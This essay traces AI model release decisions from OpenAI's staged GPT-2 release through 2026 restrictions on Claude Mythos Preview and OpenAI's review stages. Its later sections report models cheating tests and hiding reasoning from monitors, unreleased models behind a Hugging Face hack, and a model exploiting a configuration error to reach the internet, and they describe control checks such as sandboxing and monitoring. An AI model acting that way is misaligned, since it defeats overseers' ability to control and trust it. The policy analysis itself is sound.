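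Four research groups studied the larger models before their release, including the teams at Cornell and the Middlebury Institute. The other two were a group at the University of Oregon that worked on tests for bias and a group at the University of Texas at Austin that worked on detecting text from fine-tuned models.

Under the contract that Solaiman and colleagues summarise, a partner could use the model only for an agreed research purpose and could not pass it on. The partner had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. Only the partner's liability was unlimited. These terms protected the weights but also gave OpenAI a partial veto over research on its own model.

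Everyone else had only the samples that OpenAI published in May and could not try their own prompts on the two largest models. OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each combination of model size and sampling setting.

### Was there anything to fear?

Many language researchers saw nothing new in GPT-2, which was a larger version of GPT-1 and improved the record perplexity on Wikipedia articles by only 0.8. One researcher joked on Twitter that this small gain had made the model dangerous. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that the critics were citing the wrong result, since GPT-2 had improved far more on LAMBADA, which depends on long context. Lowe, who had worked on dialogue systems, remembered searching his own models' output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence. The critics were right that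 the method was old, but the quality of the writing was new, and only the quality matters to someone who wants to misuse the model.

Hugh Zhang, also at Stanford, doubted the quality too. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he noted that OpenAI had picked both the unicorn story and its prompt, and that a nonsensical prompt can hide nonsense in the answer. The story also gives the animals a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang thought none of the samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly, but he had looked at the wrong page of unselected samples. After one of GPT-2's developers pointed this out, he added a correction saying that the raw samples were much closer to the selected ones. This removed much of his evidence, but the contradiction in the unicorn story remained.

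Zelikman worried mainly about astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause, which does not require long, consistent stories. When an American regulator proposed to end its net neutrality rules, someone flooded it with fake supporting comments that were recognizable by their nearly identical wording. Hiring people to write more varied comments is slow and expensive, but GPT-2 could produce short, varied ones cheaply. Lowe added that governments already hired thousands of people for such work, and that automation would let groups that could not afford this do the same.

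The later evidence supports this worry only in part. Solaiman and colleagues found in November that it was still hard to get consistently convincing messages from a model without a lot of human supervision. Automation saves much less work if someone has to check every comment.

### Would public awareness be enough?

Zhang's most original argument divides dangerous technologies into two kinds. Destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, harm people whether or not they know about the technology, so society has to restrict access. Deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could fool people by having his enemies removed from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered. Today schoolchildren can use Photoshop, and society has coped because everyone has heard of it. Zhang expected people to become similarly sceptical of generated text.

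Zelikman answered that text is different, because people get most of their information through language and use pictures mainly as support. Scepticism also has drawbacks. A reader who knows that half of the comments on a forum are fake still doesn't know which half. Websites could verify every user, but that would threaten anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trust, but that would strengthen echo chambers.

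Zhang's argument also supports publicity more than releasing the weights. People can learn from an announcement, a small public model and a few samples that machines write plausible news, and OpenAI had provided all three. Zhang replied that few people outside the field read research blogs, while applications that outsiders build from open models reach a much wider public.

### Cost, delay and openness

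Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, estimated the cost of copying GPT-2. Using ten rented servers at $7.34 an hour each, it would take about a month and cost roughly $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy the equipment for about $20,000. A government planning to influence an election could easily afford this, but often a small organisation that wanted to study or counter the resulting propaganda could not.

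But Howard also saw value in a delay. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually help people prepare before publishing the details. Howard did not want AI researchers to treat as normal the equivalent of a zero-day, an attack through a flaw that nobody has had time to fix. His conclusion on whether OpenAI should release the model was "Frankly, I don't know." Zelikman expected a copy to appear within a few months and thought lawmakers could use the time.

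Zhang also objected that secrecy would damage research. Scientists check surprising claims by running each other's code, and they save months by building on each other's models. If a laboratory as influential as OpenAI stopped sharing, others might follow. To address this, Zelikman proposed giving the model to non-profit institutions under contract, much as OpenAI later did with its partners. Their positions were closer than their titles suggest. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date, while Zelikman thought an open-ended refusal would put more pressure on lawmakers.

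### Publicity or practice?

The charge that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to get attention is hard to test. Lowe, who interned there in 2017, believed that his former colleagues were sincere but conceded that outsiders could not know. OpenAI was a non-profit that depended on donations, so it gained from press coverage. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly warn about a new ability without also claiming credit for it. An honest warning would therefore have looked much like a boast, so the announcement is weak evidence of either motive.

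Lowe and Zelikman thought the exercise was worthwhile even if GPT-2 was fairly harmless, because researchers needed practice before they built something more harmful. Lowe proposed a safety checklist for authors and a workshop to agree on standards.

*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) describes an essay by Jack Clark, who helped make OpenAI's decision to stage the release. Clark compared predicting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. He saw this as a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now. Willison notes that by then, training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20.

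### A student changes his mind

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced on 6 June 2019 that he had replicated the largest GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he said he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours on it and had never worked with this type of model before. Google lent him the computing power, which he valued at about $43,000.

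Clark and two of GPT-2's developers called Leahy within a day or so. They told him more about possible misuse, including Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea, but he still leaned towards release. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then told him that publishing this particular model would probably do little harm, but that laboratories would one day need time to check something truly dangerous. Leahy did not want to become the famous example of someone who refused to wait. On 13 June he announced that he would keep the model private.

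His model was a poor copy. According to Leahy's *Addendum* (2019), its perplexity on LAMBADA was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2, and he doubted that it wrote better than the smallest version of GPT-2. Withholding it therefore prevented very little misuse. The episode does show that an argument about norms could persuade someone when warnings about GPT-2 itself had not. But it is only one case, and it depended on a student who had publicly asked people to change his mind.

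### The copies that did appear

The University of Washington team behind Grover, a fake-news generator, first asked OpenAI for access to GPT-2. The team's lead researcher, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that OpenAI offered only a demonstration version of one of the middle-sized models, with no way to change how it sampled words. The team built its own model instead, published the training code in May, and gave the largest version to researchers who asked by email, after Zellers had looked up their names on Google.

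On 20 August, OpenAI noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. Two days later, two master's students at Brown released one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues adapted Grover's code in *OpenGPT-2* and reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They argued that if two students with no experience of language modelling could do this, many other people could too. They also repeated the Grover team's argument that defenders need such models.

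The students put the cost of training at about $50,000, which matches Howard's estimate. They trained ten models, so the whole project used about $500,000 of computing, which Google donated. The first model turned out to be the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could have done it for less than $10,000. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* reported in its headline that they had done it "at a fraction of the cost", but OpenAI had not given GPT-2's cost in its announcement.

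According to Gokaslan, Google had a commercial reason to help, because researchers who built on code written for Google's chips would later have to rent those chips. Google's team asked the students to release the model quietly. In September, Salesforce published CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it delayed access to a model like the full GPT-2 by four to seven months. The estimate is reasonable, since the Brown model appeared six months after the announcement. It also means that for at least the last two months of the staged release, OpenAI was withholding the full model when people could already download a comparable one elsewhere.

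### How the findings entered the final decision

OpenAI published its reasons with the full model in November. They did not all point the same way.

| Finding | Bearing on release |
|---|---|
| Readers' credibility score rose only from 6.72 to 6.91 between the two largest models | For: OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release |
| No strong evidence of misuse | For |
| People had built writing aids, code completion and games with smaller versions | For |
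| Others had published models of similar size | For: withholding now protected less |
| Fine-tuned versions could write extremist propaganda | Against, though the public versions could be fine-tuned too |
| OpenAI's detector was about 95 percent accurate | Against: OpenAI had said in August that a working system probably needed 99.9 percent or more |
| Bias tests found no significant difference between the two largest models in gender, race or religion | Neither way |

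OpenAI cited the weak result on detection as a reason for release, saying that the full model would help others study detection. The credibility score had the clearest influence. In August, OpenAI had cited a survey in which 72 percent of one group found GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, and said that such results made it more cautious. In November, it cited the small gain in credibility between models as a reason to release the full model. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns how convincing GPT-2 was, and the second concerns how much more convincing the full model would be.

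Comparing the largest model with the one before it was the right test for November, since OpenAI could not recall the 774M weights. But a developer who compares each model only with the previous one can approve a series of small increases without considering the total. Credibility rose more between the 355M and 774M models than between the 774M model and the largest one, but the Cornell researchers did not run that survey until October, after OpenAI had released the 774M model in August.

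A senior OpenAI staff member confirmed to Shevlane that the spread of similar models also contributed to the decision. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer workable because determined people could reproduce the model anyway. OpenAI also wanted to finish the staged release so that other developers would have a complete example to learn from.

### What the experiment could prove

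OpenAI called its policy an experiment, but it had no comparison case. To find out whether staging prevented harm, researchers would need to compare it with the release of a similar model all at once. Salesforce's release of CTRL came closest, but seven months of public warnings had already prepared people for it. If nobody misused GPT-2 in 2019, the delay may have worked, or the model may never have been very useful to criminals and propagandists.

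The copies of GPT-2 slightly strengthen the evidence from OpenAI's forum monitoring, except about the most skilled groups, which OpenAI could hardly observe. From late August, anyone could download a model about as good as the full GPT-2, and OpenAI had still found no strong evidence of misuse by November. But ten weeks is a short time to build and run a disinformation campaign.

The delay also did not automatically produce the research that OpenAI needed. A senior staff member told Shevlane that a colleague had warned him in April 2019 that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions. OpenAI had also not decided in advance how to use the results. In August it said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774M model could change its plans. It did not say which findings or how much misuse would be enough, so nobody can say whether the evidence met its standard.

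### Publication norms

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the debate over GPT-2 a step in the right direction, but noted that researchers did not agree on firm norms in 2019. In March of that year, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include the large AI companies, invited researchers and managers to a small dinner. The guests disagreed about whether laboratories should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them, though one senior manager left planning to look into such checks.

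Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 released no model larger than OpenAI's public ones, and NVIDIA published the code for its model of 8.3 billion weights but not the weights themselves. A Hugging Face employee said that releasing a larger model would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work the company had borrowed from. AI21 thought people exaggerated the risk of fake news but deferred to colleagues who had thought hard about it. OpenAI's senior staff member believed that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad press. The companies' restraint shows that OpenAI had led them to expect criticism for releasing large models, but not that it had convinced them the models were dangerous.

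Shevlane argues that companies could follow such a norm more easily than universities. A company can block a paper, and it employs lawyers and press officers who worry about its reputation. Academic researchers work in hundreds of institutions and need publications to advance their careers. They also had a grievance, because most of them got the larger models no earlier than the public did. Many thought that finding a model's weaknesses was their job, and some of those who copied GPT-2 did so because they could not get access to it.

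Solaiman and colleagues ended with three recommendations, including that AI developers agree on principles for weighing the benefits and harms of publication, which OpenAI had found difficult to do case by case. They also recommended better ways to share models with outside researchers. They suggested vetting a researcher once for access to several models, whereas OpenAI had negotiated each agreement separately. They acknowledged that adding partners makes a leak more likely, but that excluding researchers disadvantages those who can't afford to train such models.

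Their last recommendation was that laboratories talk to one another before publishing. OpenAI had not known how soon others would have similar models, and it mostly failed to find out how far attempts to copy GPT-2 had progressed. GPT-2's developers also did not answer Gokaslan and Cohen, who had written to them several times with technical questions before releasing their copy.

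## Release decisions after GPT-2

OpenAI ended the staged release of GPT-2 by publishing the weights, which it could not take back. When it offered GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and ran the model on its own servers, and most leading American developers now do the same with their best models. In April 2026 Anthropic went further and limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Anthropic had measured this danger far better than OpenAI had measured the dangers of GPT-2, but its measurements had little to do with how well the model writes or how its text affects readers.

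### Forms of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks ways of releasing a model from closed to open. (She was also the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2.) Her six levels are fully closed, staged, hosted behind a simple interface, available through an API (which lets other programs send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open, where the developer publishes the training data as well. A developer also has to decide whether to admit everyone or only people it has approved. Most decisions since GPT-2 have been between four arrangements:

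| Access | What the developer can reverse | What outsiders can test |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Any use of the model, unless someone steals the weights | Nothing beyond the samples and scores that the developer publishes |
| Vetted partners | Each partner's access, if the developer runs the model | Partners can try their own prompts, within the terms of their agreement |
| Hosted service | Access for one user or for everyone | Answers to any permitted prompt, but not the weights |
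| Downloadable weights | Nothing that people have already downloaded | Almost anything, including behaviour after fine-tuning |

A developer that hosts its model has records of how people use it, which is how OpenAI finds propagandists among its customers. The developer can also add filters after release. But researchers who find a fault in a hosted model may be unable to reproduce it once the developer changes the model. Users can still sometimes learn more than the developer intended. Solaiman notes that outsiders worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models by running a set of standard tests through OpenAI's API.

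Downloadable weights are better for research, but they let users remove the safety controls. Limiting downloads to approved people is unreliable, because any of them can pass the file on. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

Solaiman found that closed or limited access had become more common for language models since GPT-2. Developers mostly kept models with fewer than six billion parameters open, while large companies tended to keep their more powerful ones closed. She warns that this concentrates power in a few companies, which also decide who may study their models.

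A published model can still be out of reach for most people. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al., 2025) separates release, meaning whether a component is available and to whom, from access, meaning whether people can use it in practice. The paper divides access into resourcing, usability and utility. Resourcing includes the computers needed to run a model. At two bytes per weight, the largest GPT-2 takes up 3 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop, while Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, more than ten 80-gigabyte data-centre chips can hold. Usability depends on the skill a person needs, and ChatGPT's simple interface opened language models to people who could not program. Utility is how well the model serves a particular purpose. A model that writes poor Bangla is of little use in Dhaka for either teaching or propaganda.

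The risk from a published model can grow after its release. If chips become cheaper or someone builds an easy-to-use interface, more people can use the same weights, and the developer can no longer control who does.

### GPT-3's service and LLaMA's weights

OpenAI opened its GPT-3 API in June 2020 to people who applied for access. At first they could only send prompts and receive text. The API let OpenAI watch for misuse and cut off customers, which it couldn't do with GPT-2. OpenAI could also charge for each request, so the decision to offer an API is weak evidence of how dangerous it thought the model was.

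In February 2023, Meta gave LLaMA's weights to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week, someone had posted them online, and anyone with suitable hardware could run the model. Meta later made newer versions, such as Llama 3.1, generally available for download.

Few developers copied OpenAI's approach of releasing smaller versions of GPT-2 before larger ones. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how companies instead settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. They began to hire people to provoke bad behaviour from models before launch, and to publish system cards, which report a model's safety tests. In 2026, however, Anthropic withheld a model. The engineer Chip Huyen said in 2019 that staging GPT-2's release did little good because others could easily copy the work, but that it might matter as a precedent.

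### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to help secure important software. About 40 more organisations got access to check software that many people depend on. Headlines again used the phrase "too dangerous to release". In the system card, Anthropic said more soberly that a large increase in capabilities had led it not to make the model generally available. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that a primary motivation was the model's ability to turn software flaws into exploits, which are working ways to take advantage of those flaws.

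Anthropic reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent on a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 66.6 percent for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, on flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

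OpenAI based its case for withholding GPT-2 on selected samples and predictions of misuse. A software flaw is easier to verify than the effect of a fake article, because a program's maintainers can reproduce the flaw and publish a fix.

A low success rate is also less of an obstacle for exploits than for propaganda. Anyone using GPT-2 for propaganda had to read many drafts and discard the bad ones, but a computer can check whether an exploit works. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, someone can run the model a thousand times, keep about ten successes and read none of the failures. Defenders have the same advantage when they look for flaws to repair.

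The 2026 delay of Mythos Preview had a more definite purpose than the delay of GPT-2. Howard had compared releasing GPT-2 to publishing a software flaw before anyone could prepare for it, but a reader's willingness to believe a plausible article cannot be repaired the way software can. Mythos Preview involved actual software flaws, which partners could repair before similar models became common.

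Still, most of the figures came from Anthropic. Outsiders can confirm individual flaws once vendors have published fixes, but they can't easily check a total in the thousands. As with the full GPT-2 in early 2019, most researchers could not try the model themselves.

### Warning or marketing?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Some security experts also doubted the strongest claims, which independent tests partly supported. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on security puzzles and simulated multi-step attacks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on the simulations and calls the model a step up from earlier ones, in a field where AI was already improving fast. But the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on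 its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The institute recommended ordinary precautions such as regular updates and strong access controls. The Decoder wrote that comparable models were probably not far behind.

Other experts had also noticed the change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said AI-written reports of flaws had long been obviously wrong and rather funny, but then "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched." Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek had argued in March, before Anthropic's announcement, that AI agents would transform the search for flaws.

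These accounts suggest that the danger was real. They also show that people were already finding real flaws with other AI tools, so restricting one model could only delay the danger. Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build excitement, but he thought the security risks were credible and the extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

Altman was a competitor, and his company later adopted a similar restriction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a group of testers would get first access to the most advanced security abilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. This makes it less plausible that such limits are only a sales technique. It doesn't prove that Anthropic was right in April, because OpenAI was judging a different model several months later.

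### From partners to the public

Anthropic had planned from the start to offer models of this class more widely. It intended to try new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model, much as OpenAI had used each public version of GPT-2 as a test for the next.

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards block questions about sensitive biology and help with hacking infrastructure. Partners who already had Mythos Preview received Claude Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted, and Anthropic worked with the US government on that model's deployment.

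OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages by model size, giving everyone the same version at each stage. Anthropic staged access by permitted use, which it could do only because it ran the models itself. This arrangement is safe only if the filters work. The dates alone are compatible with two interpretations. A sceptic could argue that a model ready for public release after nine weeks was never very dangerous, while Anthropic could reply that it had used the time to build safeguards.

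Vetting also raises Solaiman's concern about concentrated power, since the first partners included some of the world's richest companies. Anthropic did donate $4 million to open-source security groups and later admitted more partners. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access.

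### The government's request

In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of talks with two government offices, one for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy.

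In 2019 OpenAI picked its own research partners, and the harms it named were mostly from text. In this case, officials were to approve the customers, and Stan describes their concern as cybersecurity rather than content. OpenAI then launched the model, and its later system cards use a version called GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

### Models that stay inside

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some wanted to reserve such models for internal use, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Researchers worried that the models cheat to pass tests and hide their reasoning from the programs that monitor them.

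The sources were anonymous, and "many employees" is not a measured share. But their fears fit events the companies have acknowledged. In July, unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, which distributes GPT-2. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because one of them had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

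A model that can act on computers by itself can do harm while it is still inside the laboratory. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The people who debated GPT-2 assumed the opposite, which was reasonable because GPT-2 could only write text.

Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive announced several delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers must slow down enough to proceed safely. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend).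 Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay.

Amodei wrote that the six-week delay applied to pretraining, although Johnson (2026) links it to the release of a finished model in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) also reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That pause has no fixed length and is to last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

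Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This small gap also limits what one company can achieve by waiting, since a rival may soon release a similar model, as the Brown students did with GPT-2. This is partly why Amodei wants legislation that would apply to every developer.

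### How tests decide a release

OpenAI did not say in 2019 what result would stop it from releasing GPT-2, but it now publishes some conditions in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards even while developing the model.

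A worrying test result leads to stronger safeguards, which may be enough to allow the release. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and the company released it on 3 September 2026 with additional safeguards. Whether the safeguards are sufficient is still a matter of judgement. An internal group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

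OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the process into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes the main checks:

| Stage | Checks and controls |
|---|---|
| Research | No live internet access; teams of models try to break out of the isolated system; monitors track all activity |
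| Use by employees | Tests of whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors notice unsafe actions |
| Release to outsiders | Further safety tests, a study of alerts from internal use, and tests by outside parties |

OpenAI says it has held back models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra. This is better evidence that the reviews matter than a written procedure is, though it comes from OpenAI itself. Outside researchers have also begun to assess the company's models and safeguards on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four research organisations whose staff do this, including METR and Apollo Research. Anthropic has made similar arrangements.

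### How much of the testing concerns writing

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tests written answers on difficult conversations based on real use, because recent models had come close to full marks on its older tests. The main score is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. As with other stress tests, the error rates don't show how often ordinary users get a bad answer.

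Another set of tests uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. In the hardest version, an automated attacker makes n attempts, adapting to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. As with toxicity probability, the result depends heavily on the number of attempts.

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* gives a rough idea of how much attention such tests get. Before the part on dangerous capabilities, which starts on page 71, the card has 64 pages of tests and related material:

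| Subject | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers, jailbreaks, health, false statements | 13 | 20% |
| Alignment | 23 | 36% |
| Whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning | 28 | 44% |

About a fifth of these pages are mainly about what the model writes for users, and even those include tests of images and of actions taken with software. The share of the whole card is smaller, because these pages exclude the part on dangerous capabilities. Page counts are a crude measure of importance, and some of the alignment tests also check whether the model deceives users in writing. The longest part is about the reasoning the model writes for itself before it answers.

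In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the tests of written answers check whether the text is safe or true. No heading before page 71 mentions originality, variety, style or persuasion, and the capability levels don't cover these qualities either. The card lists three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. These don't include misleading news, impersonation or spam, which OpenAI gave as reasons for withholding GPT-2.

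OpenAI now deals with such misuse mainly after release, by investigating accounts. But laws have brought some of it back into risk assessment. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to explain how the company meets Californian and European requirements, covers "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks and weapons.
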